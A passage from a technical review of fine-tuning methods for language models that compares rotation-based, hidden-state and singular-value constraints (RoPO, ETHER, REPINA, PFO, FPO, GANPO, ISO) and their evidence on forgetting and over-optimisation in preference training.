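on both sides of the weight matrix, with two trainable unit vectors $u$ and $v$ for each block. When $u = v$, it changes nothing. When they are perpendicular, it erases the direction $u$ and doubles the direction $v$, which no orthogonal matrix can do. ETHER+ changed the energy even more than Naive did, yet it had the best subject match and map overlap.

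Bini and colleagues conclude that limiting the transformation's distance from the identity matters more than preserving energy. Their results support this only in part. ETHER's reflections are always at a distance of 2 from the identity, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, and its poor subject match suggests that this distance was too large for that task. For ETHER+, the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2(u^\top v)^2}$, so it ranges from 0 to 1.41. But these figures apply to a single block. With $n$ blocks, ETHER's total distance is $2\sqrt{n}$, so the bound weakens as the number of blocks grows.

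### How far the image results apply to language models

Bini and colleagues also tested language models but did not include Naive. They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and tested it on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Method | Preserves angles | Trainable parameters, millions | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA |
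|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 41.81 | 42.92 | 38.95 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | no | 4.19 | 43.61 | 46.16 | 42.21 |
| OFT | yes | 2.09 | 42.92 | 44.88 | 41.11 |
| ETHER | yes | 0.26 | 44.57 | 45.14 | 41.83 |
| ETHER+ | no | 1.04 | 44.87 | 46.50 | 43.51 |

LoRA beat OFT on all three tests, and ETHER+ beat ETHER. These comparisons provide no evidence that preserving angles helps, although the methods also differ in parameter count and in how they change the weights. ETHER's results are also evidence against weight distance as a simple explanation. ETHER used 32 blocks in matrices with an internal width of 4,096. If the weights are spread evenly over all directions, its reflections move them by $2\sqrt{32/4096}$, or about 18% of their norm. The public DPO stage that produced Zephyr moved Mistral's weights by only 0.7%.

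None of these experiments used preference training. The Alpaca run trained the model to imitate example answers, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of two answers and can lower both. A constraint that makes no difference in a short SFT run might still help under prolonged DPO. The image results therefore show that fine-tuning can work well without preserving energy, but they don't show whether preserving it helps RoPO.

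Householder reflection adaptation builds $R$ from $r$ reflections and has a setting for the strength of orthogonality. This setting controls whether the reflection vectors are perpendicular to one another. $R$ is orthogonal at every setting, so the angles between neurons never change, and varying the setting does not provide the missing test in language models.

What the setting does affect is how far and how freely $R$ can move the weights. If the $r$ vectors are exactly perpendicular, their product is

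$$R = I - 2\sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i u_i^\top,$$

which is always at a distance of $2\sqrt{r}$ from the identity. With eight vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it moves evenly spread weights by about 9% of their norm. Without the requirement, pairs of equal vectors can cancel and leave the weights unchanged. Varying this setting therefore tests a trade-off between freedom and regularity within rotations and reflections, not the value of preserving angles.

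### Fewer parameters and less drift

LoRA can reduce forgetting without fixing any angles. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on programming and mathematics. The models trained with LoRA usually learned less of the new subject than those with every weight trained, but they kept more of their earlier abilities. LoRA also limited forgetting in the RoPO experiments, where it kept nearly as much accuracy on the earlier commonsense questions as RoPO did.

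RoPO also won more comparisons than LoRA, so it may balance learning and forgetting better. But LoRA's lower win rate may come from its learning rate, and a LoRA run that learned more might also forget more. With only one setting per method, we can't tell whether RoPO strikes a better balance or the methods differ in how much they were trained.

Output drift offers a more general explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained by SFT for the same performance on a new task. With either method, the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. In a small image-classification problem, they also trained a model by SFT on correct labels chosen to keep this divergence low. It forgot even less than the model trained by reinforcement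 learning, so the amount of drift mattered more than the training method.

If the same holds for preference training, RoPO would reduce forgetting mainly by keeping the outputs close to the reference model, and any other method with the same KL divergence should do about as well. The comparison between RoPO and DPO at $\beta = 0.3$ is some evidence against this, but it was indirect and measured win rates rather than forgetting.

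### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of fixed angles, researchers would need a control that matches RoPO in everything else. The 2024 version is convenient for this because its matrix consists entirely of Givens rotations. The control could replace each rotation with a matrix that has one parameter, acts on the same two coordinates and also starts as the identity, but is not orthogonal:

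$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} \cosh\theta & \sinh\theta \\ \sinh\theta & \cosh\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\cosh\theta = (e^\theta + e^{-\theta})/2$ and $\sinh\theta = (e^\theta - e^{-\theta})/2$. For small $\theta$, both matrices are equally far from the identity, so a given learning rate produces steps of nearly the same size. The control stretches one diagonal direction by $e^\theta$ and shrinks the other by the same factor. At $\theta = 0.1$, it reduces the angle between the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 90 to 78.6 degrees, while the rotation leaves it at 90.

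The experiment would apply both methods to the same query and value matrices of the same SFT model, with trainable neuron lengths in each. It would also include LoRA and ordinary DPO restricted to those matrices. It would test each method with several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and random seeds, and continue training well past the peak win rate. Researchers could then compare win rates and losses on earlier tasks at equal KL divergence.

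If fixed angles help, RoPO should do better than the non-orthogonal control at the same KL divergence. If training few parameters is enough to help, the two should perform alike and both should beat DPO on the full matrices. If output drift explains the benefit, all the methods should follow roughly the same curve of performance against KL divergence, and RoPO should differ only in stopping at a safer point on it.

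## Experiments that constrain hidden states directly

RoPO constrains the weights, but fixed angles between neurons do not guarantee that hidden states stay varied or useful. Other methods leave the weights free and penalise changes in the hidden states or in what the model computes from them. If representation collapse causes over-optimisation, such penalties should help at least as much as a rotation constraint. These penalties predate DPO and were first used on text classifiers.

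### R3F and R4F: penalising sensitivity to noise

Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to stop fine-tuning from making hidden states less useful for other tasks. Their method, R3F, adds a little random noise to the model's input and penalises the resulting change in its output. If $f$ computes the hidden state and $g$ is the classifier on top, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{R3F}} = L + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(g(f(x)) \,\|\, g(f(x+z))\big).$$

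Here $L$ is the ordinary task loss, $z$ is noise on a scale of 0.00001, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. A second version, R4F, also divides each of the classifier's weight matrices by its largest singular value, so that no matrix can magnify differences between hidden states.

R3F compares the current model with itself, so nothing in the loss pulls the hidden states towards the pretrained ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues use an inequality to argue that limiting change in the outputs also limits change in the hidden states. The argument works if the classifier $g$ is invertible, but one that turns 1,024 numbers into two or three probabilities discards most of its input. In general the inequality runs the other way, because applying the same function to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart.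 The hidden states could lose everything the classifier ignores without changing the output, so the case for R3F depends on its experiments.

When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on sentiment and probed on six other tasks, either R3F or R4F did best on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning did worst. In another experiment, the model learned sentiment and then three more tasks in sequence. At each stage, a new linear layer was trained to predict sentiment from the hidden states, and it performed worse after ordinary fine-tuning than after R3F or R4F. R4F also preserved more information than ordinary fine-tuning when the model went through a cycle of four tasks three times.

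The gains on the trained tasks were mostly small. On XNLI, which tests inference in 15 languages after training in English, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F. R3F also improved the summaries written by BART, a generative model. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, rose from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles. The probing tests used RoBERTa, so they don't show whether BART improved because its hidden states kept more information.

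### REPINA: reconstructing the old hidden states

Razdaibiedina and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one directly. Their method, REPINA, adds the penalty

$$\lambda \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_x \|f_{\mathrm{pre}}(x) - \phi(f_{\mathrm{fin}}(x))\|^2,$$

where $f_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{fin}}$ give the hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and $\Phi$ is a set of permitted transformations. If $\Phi$ contains only the identity, the penalty discourages all movement. If $\Phi$ contains small neural networks, the hidden states can shift, rotate or change scale at little cost, provided that a network can reconstruct the old states from the new ones. This second version penalises lost information, which is closer to what Aghajanyan and colleagues meant by collapse.

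When BERT-large, an older language-understanding model, was fine-tuned on 13 tasks with five random seeds, one of the two REPINA versions scored highest on ten of them. The table shows averages for REPINA and competing methods, including weight consolidation, which penalises distance from the pretrained weights. The probing score is the average over tasks on which the model was not fine-tuned. The spread score is the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between hidden states.

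| Method | Trained task | Probing | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.2 | 39.4 | 92 |
| R3F | 82.5 | 38.5 | 93 |
| Resetting the top layers | 83.3 | 44.0 | 90 |
| Weight consolidation | 83.6 | 43.2 | 118 |
| Training on noisy inputs | 83.7 | 41.7 | 118 |
| REPINA, identity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 134 |
| REPINA, small network | 84.4 | 47.1 | 91 |

R3F scored slightly lower on probing than ordinary fine-tuning here, so its earlier advantage did not carry over to this model and these tasks. REPINA with a small network raised the probing score by 7.7 points but did not increase the spread, so hidden states can remain useful without being widely spread. A plausible explanation is that the network can magnify a direction that fine-tuning has shrunk, which keeps the penalty low even when the variance has become concentrated.

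Doubling the length of every hidden state quadruples the spread score, even though the states cover no more directions than before. Part of the identity version's high score could therefore come from longer vectors.

REPINA's gains on the trained tasks are also uneven. On the six tasks outside GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, the small-network version beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.5 points on average. Most of that gain came from one science dataset, SciTail, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.6% and REPINA scored 94.8%. Without SciTail, the average gain was 0.8 points. Weight consolidation reached 94.0% on SciTail, so avoiding the low score did not require a penalty on hidden states.

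The table leaves out failed runs, and much of the practical benefit came from avoiding them. With failed runs included, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 64.7, weight consolidation 81.4 and REPINA's identity version 84.0. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the three averages were 58.0, 72.2 and 78.1. REPINA lost 5.9 points to the wrong labels and ordinary fine-tuning lost 6.7, so the wrong labels explain little of the large gap between them.

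### When output constraints stop working

Preference training usually limits drift by constraining the model's outputs. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found a case in which an output constraint fails because the hidden states have collapsed. They studied agents that learn to play Atari games or control robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents learned with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF.

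PPO collects a batch of experience, then makes several passes over it. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action in some state divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch, and let $A$ estimate how much better the action was than average. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip replaces any value outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. If the action was good and $\rho$ has passed $1+\epsilon$, raising its probability further brings no reward, so that example stops contributing to the gradient.

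Clipping works well if training on one state has little effect on others. Suppose the last hidden layer has collapsed to a single number, which is 1 in state $x$ and 10 in state $y$. The agent chooses between two actions by multiplying this number by a weight for each, and at first both actions have a probability of 0.5. If the first action was good in both states and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, clipping should stop its probability at 0.6. The probability reaches 0.6 in $y$ first, and $y$ stops contributing to the update, but training on $x$ continues to raise the same weight. By the time the probability in $x$ reaches 0.6, the probability in $y$ is 0.98. If the hidden states were perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the probability in each state would depend on separate weights and stop at 0.6.

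Moalla and colleagues measured rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer. Rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight MuJoCo set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. More passes over each batch sped up the decline in rank. Near the collapse, the average of the probability ratios below $1-\epsilon$ fell far below that limit, as the argument predicts. The agents also became worse at learning new outputs within a fixed training budget, which helps explain why they did not recover.

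Most of the collapsed agents' neurons output zero for every input, so the agents chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Their outputs had high entropy, whereas the usual complaint about preference-tuned language models is that they concentrate probability on too few answers.

To test whether stabilising the hidden layer would help, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty called Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO):

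$$L_{\mathrm{PFO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \|\phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t)\|^2\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the input to the last hidden layer's activation function, and "old" refers to the agent that collected the latest batch. The penalty applies to this input because a neuron that always outputs zero passes back no gradient through its output. PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of inactive neurons and brought the probability ratios closer to their limits. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, it eliminated the performance collapses that occurred without it.

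These experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation between rank and performance, but PFO also slows every change in the network, which might help for other reasons. A low rank was not always harmful, either. Sharing hidden layers between the agent and the network that estimates its future rewards reduced the highest ranks in those two games but prevented many failures. The link between rank and clipping appeared only when representations were very poor, which for Atari meant ranks below ten.

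A modest fall in rank is not a reason to expect the same failure in a language model. The lowest effective rank that Liu and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.58 of its dimensions, or about 890 directions. The two measures of rank differ, but 890 is far above single digits. Moalla and colleagues also used small networks and did not test Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Their networks lacked the normalisation layers that stop vectors from growing without limit in most language models.

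The argument applies less directly to a KL penalty than to clipping, because clipping only removes the incentive to move an output further, while a KL penalty pushes back once the output has moved. In the example above, the penalty would resist the change in $y$, but only by also limiting the improvement in $x$, because both depend on the same weight. The penalty would also do nothing for states or prompts where nobody measures the divergence.

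Part of this mechanism occurs in language models, since Razin and colleagues traced likelihood displacement to pairs of answers with similar hidden states. However, that similarity came from the preference pairs and did not require an earlier collapse, so their finding does not confirm the full sequence Moalla and colleagues describe.

### Hidden-state penalties in preference training

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a KL penalty on generated answers was still the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. The textbook adds that many alternatives had appeared in a line of research and then been dropped from its next model. Several recent alternatives act inside the network.

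Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, propose Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO). They pass each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which fewer than 50 are strongly active. For an answer $y$, they pool each feature's activity over all tokens and compare the trained model with the reference model:

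$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I}\big(\bar c_{\theta,i} - \bar c_{\mathrm{ref},i}\big)^2.$$

The set $I$ contains the $k$ most active features in each model, and $\bar c_i$ is the pooled activity of feature $i$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, as in DPO, with

$$u = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma - \alpha\beta\big(D(y_l) - D(y_w)\big).$$

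Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\gamma$ is the same length-adjusted difference under the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the constraint.

During training, the algorithm treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant. The gradient therefore discourages feature changes on rejected answers but has no term that directly restrains them on chosen ones. The penalty is also inside $\sigma$, so its gradient shrinks along with the preference gradient once the model separates a pair clearly. A penalty added outside, as in REPINA, would keep acting when the preference loss is small. The RoPO paper attributes the damage to suppressing rejected answers, so FPO may still limit over-optimisation, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how far hidden states drift.

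The feature list also reduces computation. Yin and colleagues built FPO as a more efficient form of TDPO, a variant of DPO that computes a KL divergence over the entire vocabulary at every token. With Gemma's vocabulary of over 250,000 tokens, a text of 1,024 tokens requires about 262 million probabilities. FPO needs only the active features, and developers can compute the reference model's values once before training. Yin and colleagues report that FPO requires 17.6% less computation than TDPO.

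The FPO paper reports win-rate gains over DPO of up to 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, though its abstract puts the gain above 5, and gains of up to 0.5 points on MT-Bench. FPO differs from DPO in both its feature penalty and its length adjustment, so a higher win rate doesn't by itself show that constraining features helped. Win rates also don't show whether the model kept information that other tasks need.

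Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*) apply a penalty to the final layer's hidden states. They argue that distances between token sequences are a poor guide to meaning, since "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" in spelling but closer to "Good morning to you" in meaning. Their method, GANPO, adds $\lambda D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the DPO loss or a similar one. Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the distributions of hidden states in the trained and reference models, and $D$ is a divergence that is zero only when the two distributions match.

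No formula gives the probability density of a hidden state, so GANPO estimates the divergence with discriminators, small networks trained to identify which model produced a hidden state. The language model is trained to make this harder. One discriminator handles chosen answers and another rejected ones. If the distributions matched exactly, the hidden states would have the same effective rank as before on those texts, so this penalty targets a loss of variety more directly than FPO does.

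Matching the distribution of hidden states would not guarantee that each text kept its own hidden state. If two texts have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and training swaps them, the distribution is unchanged, but a later layer that relied on the difference would treat each text as the other. REPINA's identity version would penalise the swap.

GANPO's discriminators have a second task, which works against exact matching. The discriminator for chosen answers learns to score the trained model's hidden states above the reference model's hidden states on rejected answers. So even when the two models match on chosen answers, this discriminator can push the trained model away from features it associates with rejected ones. The other discriminator does the reverse. The loss used in practice combines a constraint on drift with another preference signal.

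Jiang and colleagues report that GANPO consistently improves results on AlpacaEval 2, makes models more robust to random sampling and to changes in the data, and gives similar results on other tasks, with modest extra computation. They call it the first regulariser of this kind for preference training, but FPO penalised changes in internal features more than a year earlier.

Liu and colleagues' study of sequential post-training proposes a penalty on the similarity of hidden states:

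$$L_{\cos} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos^2(\tilde h_i, \tilde h_j),$$

where $\tilde h_1, \ldots, \tilde h_m$ are centred hidden states from one batch. This is closely related to the participation ratio. If the states have equal lengths, the ratio is exactly $m/(1 + (m-1)L_{\cos})$, so with 10,000 states, lowering the penalty from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the participation ratio from about 50 to 99.

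The penalty therefore falls as variance spreads over more directions, whether or not the extra variance carries useful information, so random noise in unused directions would lower it. It also doesn't compare the hidden states with those of the reference model, so they could drift a long way while becoming more varied. An improvement in rank after training with this penalty would show only that the optimiser had lowered the penalty. Measuring whether the model then learns new tasks better would be a more useful test.

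Liu and colleagues show the penalty's effects only in plots. They do give numbers for a different remedy, a short "refresh" stage of general instruction training after the last stage of SFT:

| Checkpoint | Effective rank, as a share of dimensions | Future-learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| After the last SFT stage | 0.58 | 60.7 |
| After the refresh | 0.64 | 65.2 |

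The refresh recovered 44% of the lost future-learning score. It also gave the model more general training data, which could help with a new task whatever happened to the rank. These models had not gone through preference training, and the doubts about the study's documentation apply here too.

### Rotating hidden states at run time

Some activation steering methods rotate or reflect hidden states while a model is answering. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states, without retraining it. The simplest form adds a vector associated with a desired behaviour, such as refusing a request. Another form removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. Both edits usually change the length of the hidden state.

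*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) keeps the length of each hidden state fixed. It finds a hyperplane that separates hidden states associated with good and bad behaviour, reflects the bad ones across it, and then adjusts their angle. The paper uses reflections because computing a rotation matrix between two vectors takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of their dimension, and storing a matrix for every hidden state would take too much memory.

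*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the hidden state within a plane chosen for the behaviour. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in this plane, and $h_P$ is the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies in it, setting the angle to $\theta$ gives

$$h' = (h - h_P) + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2).$$

Everything outside the plane stays the same. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4, 12) and the plane contains the first two coordinates. The part of $h$ in the plane has length 5, so rotating it to 90 degrees from the first axis gives (0, 5, 12), which has length 13, the same as $h$. Adding 10 to the first coordinate instead would give (13, 4, 12), which has length 18.1.

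The length matters because most language models rescale each hidden state before the next layer uses it. After rescaling to length 1, the third coordinate is 0.92 in both the original and the rotated vector, but 0.66 in the vector produced by addition. Adding a large vector therefore weakens the hidden state in directions that the edit was not meant to affect. A rotation avoids this side effect, and *Angular Steering* argues that confining the edit to two dimensions helps keep the text coherent. A later method, *Selective Steering* (2026), combines norm-preserving rotation with a way of choosing which layers to edit.

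Changing a hidden state's direction can still lose information even when its length is preserved. Setting every state to the same angle in the plane of the first two coordinates sends both (5, 0, 12) and (0, 5, 12) to (0, 5, 12), so later layers receive the same vector for both. Turning every state *by* the same angle would keep them distinct, but it would not bring them all to the direction associated with the desired behaviour.

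RoPO's rotation is of this second kind, because each rotated weight matrix in effect applies the same learned rotation to every token's input. RoPO's rotation affects only the queries and values that the layer computes, whereas steering changes the hidden state that later computations share. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model. Steering can't prevent over-optimisation during training, and its success in changing behaviour is not evidence that a rotation constraint preserves what a model has learned.

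## Experiments that fix singular values or restrict rotation

RoPO fixes the angles between neurons. Researchers outside preference training have fixed other parts of the weight geometry, or restored them after training, to see which changes a model needs. Most of these experiments treat a matrix's singular values and singular vectors separately. Rotating the neurons by $R$ turns $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ into $(RU)\,\Sigma V^\top$, which has the same singular values but different singular vectors on the input side. If changes in singular vectors can make a model forget, a rotation constraint does not rule out forgetting.

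### Restoring singular values or singular vectors

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained every weight of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on three reasoning tasks. In the main task, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, which shows whether the model can do the arithmetic under a rule it was not trained on.

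Accuracy under the new rule peaked at about 17% early in SFT and then fell, even though accuracy under the trained rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered some of the loss, but only when it started from intermediate SFT checkpoints, and it rarely beat the early peak. Jin and colleagues call the decline OOD forgetting. They did not study over-optimisation of a preference objective.

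To find which changes in the weights caused the loss of OOD accuracy, they took the model from the end of SFT and restored either its singular values or its singular vectors from its OOD peak. Restoring the singular values barely changed accuracy under either card rule, while restoring the singular vectors changed it much more. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first ten or the last five layers recovered OOD accuracy, and restoring them in the first 30 layers sharply reduced accuracy under the trained rule. Qwen's OOD accuracy hardly changed. The paper shows these results only as plots.

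In Llama, the forgetting came with a change in singular vectors and almost no change in singular values. RoPO also changes singular vectors, but only on the input side of each matrix. Jin and colleagues restored both sides together, so their experiment can't show whether a one-sided rotation would have caused less forgetting.

The comparison is also confounded by the size of the changes. The singular values that Jin and colleagues plotted changed by at most about 0.005 during training, so restoring all the singular vectors of a matrix undoes nearly its whole update and would be expected to affect performance more than restoring the singular values. The experiment shows that performance did not depend on the small changes in singular values, but it does not show that rotation does more damage than another change of the same size.

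Jin and colleagues also restored only the leading vectors, and found that the top 768 were enough to recover OOD accuracy in Llama. This test is more specific, but it can distort the matrix near the cut-off. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 1.01 and 1.00 along the first and second axes, and training swaps the two values. The singular vectors then swap ranks, so restoring only the top-ranked vector gives a matrix that uses the first axis twice and erases the second, even though training barely changed the matrix.

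A broader experiment measured forgetting of general abilities. After SFT on Open-R1, a set of worked reasoning examples, Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 51.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.6%. The paper labels 55.3% as the OOD peak, but the individual benchmark scores behind it match those listed elsewhere for the base model before fine-tuning. The loss was therefore apparently ordinary forgetting, with no early improvement. Jin and colleagues do not report restoring singular vectors for these runs.

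### Protecting the leading directions

Jin and colleagues also tried to prevent the forgetting during SFT. Their method removes the part of each gradient $G$ that involves the $k$ leading singular vectors, $U_k$ and $V_k$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(I - U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I - V_kV_k^\top),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $I - U_kU_k^\top$ removes whatever lies along the protected directions on one side, and $I - V_kV_k^\top$ does the same on the other.

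Such an update leaves the protected singular vectors and their singular values unchanged. It can still change the angles between neurons, which RoPO prevents. However, RoPO allows the leading directions to rotate, which this method does not.

The table shows accuracy on the card game with and without protection, at five of the twelve checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | New rule, ordinary SFT | New rule, protected | Trained rule, ordinary SFT | Trained rule, protected |
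|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| 400 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| 800 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 1,100 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
| 1,200 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |

Averaged over all twelve checkpoints, accuracy under the new rule was 11.7% with protection and 10.1% without. Accuracy under the trained rule was about the same. At the last checkpoint, protected SFT solved 18 of the 234 test problems under the new rule, and ordinary SFT solved 11. Most of the forgetting remained with protection, as accuracy under the new rule fell by 7.7 points between the first and last checkpoints, compared with 11.5 points in ordinary SFT. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary.

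The rotations it prevented were small. In ordinary SFT, the subspace of the 256 leading directions turned less than one degree from its position in the base model. If protection did help, even rotations this small can matter when they affect important directions. Limiting the size of rotations would then be a poor substitute for choosing which directions may rotate.

To prevent forgetting, OPLoRA (orthogonal projection LoRA) applies the same two-sided projection to LoRA's low-rank correction. The protected singular vectors and values therefore stay fixed however large the correction becomes. If an input to a layer lies entirely in the protected directions, the layer's output is the same as before training. The model can still lose an ability, though, because real inputs usually extend beyond those directions and training can change a layer's input by altering earlier layers.

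### Training with fixed singular values

*The Path Not Taken* and *GRRR* found that RLVR hardly changes the singular values of public models. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, turned this observation into a constraint. Their method keeps the singular values $\Sigma_0$ of the starting model and trains $U$ and $V$. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to $W$, the chain rule gives

$$G_U = G V \Sigma_0, \qquad G_V = G^\top U \Sigma_0.$$

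An ordinary optimiser such as AdamW updates $U$ and $V$ separately, with its own running averages for each. After the update, the columns of the two matrices are no longer exactly orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest one that has orthonormal columns. It then computes the new weights as $U\Sigma_0V^\top$. Because both $U$ and $V$ can rotate, the angles between neurons can change.

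Zhu and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems for 400 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Muon is another optimiser for matrices. The AdamW and Muon figures come from the best learning rates the researchers tried.

| Model | Before RLVR | AdamW | Muon | ISO with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 13.4 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.6 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 |

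On the larger model, ISO matched AdamW's final accuracy after 260 updates, in 34% less time. On coding problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score to 25.6%, compared with 24.8% for AdamW. These are corrected results, since Zhu and colleagues found that their earlier code applied an extra learning-rate adjustment to ISO but not to AdamW.

ISO's advantage more likely comes from how AdamW behaves when it updates $U$ and $V$ instead of $W$ than from fixing the singular values. When Zhu and colleagues let the singular values train as well, they moved by only 0.0065%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 29.6%, compared with 29.4% when they were fixed. Pion, another optimiser that preserves singular values, did worse than the best AdamW run on both models.

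Part of the advantage also depends on the learning rate. In a supplementary test with two random seeds and shorter answers, ISO scored 27.6% and 27.3%, and AdamW scored 24.4% and 24.8%. The gap is far larger than the difference between seeds, but both methods used a learning rate of 0.000001, which was not AdamW's best in the main experiment. The same rate also has a different effect on an entry of $U$ than on an entry of $W$.

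Zhu and colleagues also restored the original singular values in a model after more than 3,000 RLVR updates, and the model kept most of its gains. As in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the restoration undid very little, because the changes in singular values were only 3% of the size of the full update.

They also asked whether RLVR avoids changing singular values or simply makes updates that rarely affect them. For each update, they divided the share of its squared size that changes singular values by the share expected for an update in a random direction. If RLVR avoided such changes, the ratio would be well below 1. It averaged 1.02 to 1.35, depending on the type of matrix. RLVR therefore did not preserve singular values more than a random update would, which agrees with the estimate given earlier for DPO in Mistral.

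Zhu and colleagues' analysis of a vision-language model bears on one-sided rotations like RoPO's. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning, first on spatial reasoning and then on robot manipulation. Keeping the original singular values but allowing both sets of singular vectors to change left a median of 1.8% of the weight change unexplained. Keeping the subspace spanned by the leading 90% of the singular vectors on one side left 42% or 45% unexplained, depending on the side. Unconstrained training thus changed both sides, but the analysis does not test whether a model trained under a one-sided constraint could still learn the task by another route.

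The ISO results all concern task accuracy. They show that RLVR can work well with fixed singular values, but not whether the constraint reduces forgetting. Over-optimisation of the kind seen in preference training is also harder to observe in these experiments, because the reward directly checks whether the answer is correct.

### SFT and RLVR from the same base model

Comparisons of SFT with RLVR often use models that went through one stage after the other, so the two stages start from different weights. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by comparing two public models that both started from Qwen2.5-14B, one trained with RLVR and the other with SFT on a stronger model's outputs.

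| | RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Change in singular values, relative to their norm | about 0.0006% | about 1% for most matrices, 40% for attention output |
| Share of the update affecting singular values, relative to a random direction | 1.9 times | 873 times |

The large SFT changes do not necessarily mean that neurons crowded together. For the attention output matrices, the ratio in the last row averaged 4,810. An update that changed only the singular values of these 5,120 by 5,120 matrices would give a ratio of 5,120, so about 94% of the squared size of the SFT update went into the singular values. Scaling all the singular values by the same factor would leave the angles between neurons unchanged, but scaling them by different factors would generally change the angles. Computing the hyperspherical energy would distinguish the two cases.

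Jin and colleagues found almost none of these changes in the SFT runs they analysed, which used a low learning rate on narrow tasks. The two 14-billion-parameter models also differed in their data and optimisation settings, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so the contrast can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

### Why PiSSA became unstable

Low-rank methods offer another way to test which directions matter, because researchers can choose where training starts. Ordinary LoRA starts with a random matrix $A$ and with $B = 0$. PiSSA instead takes the $r$ leading singular directions out of the frozen weights and trains them:

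$$B_0 = U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}, \qquad A_0 = \Sigma_r^{1/2}V_r^\top.$$

MiLoRA does the same with the $r$ smallest singular values. Both methods had done better than LoRA in SFT, but *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards collapsed when either was trained with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm without an explicit KL penalty. Both also had larger gradients and KL divergence than LoRA.

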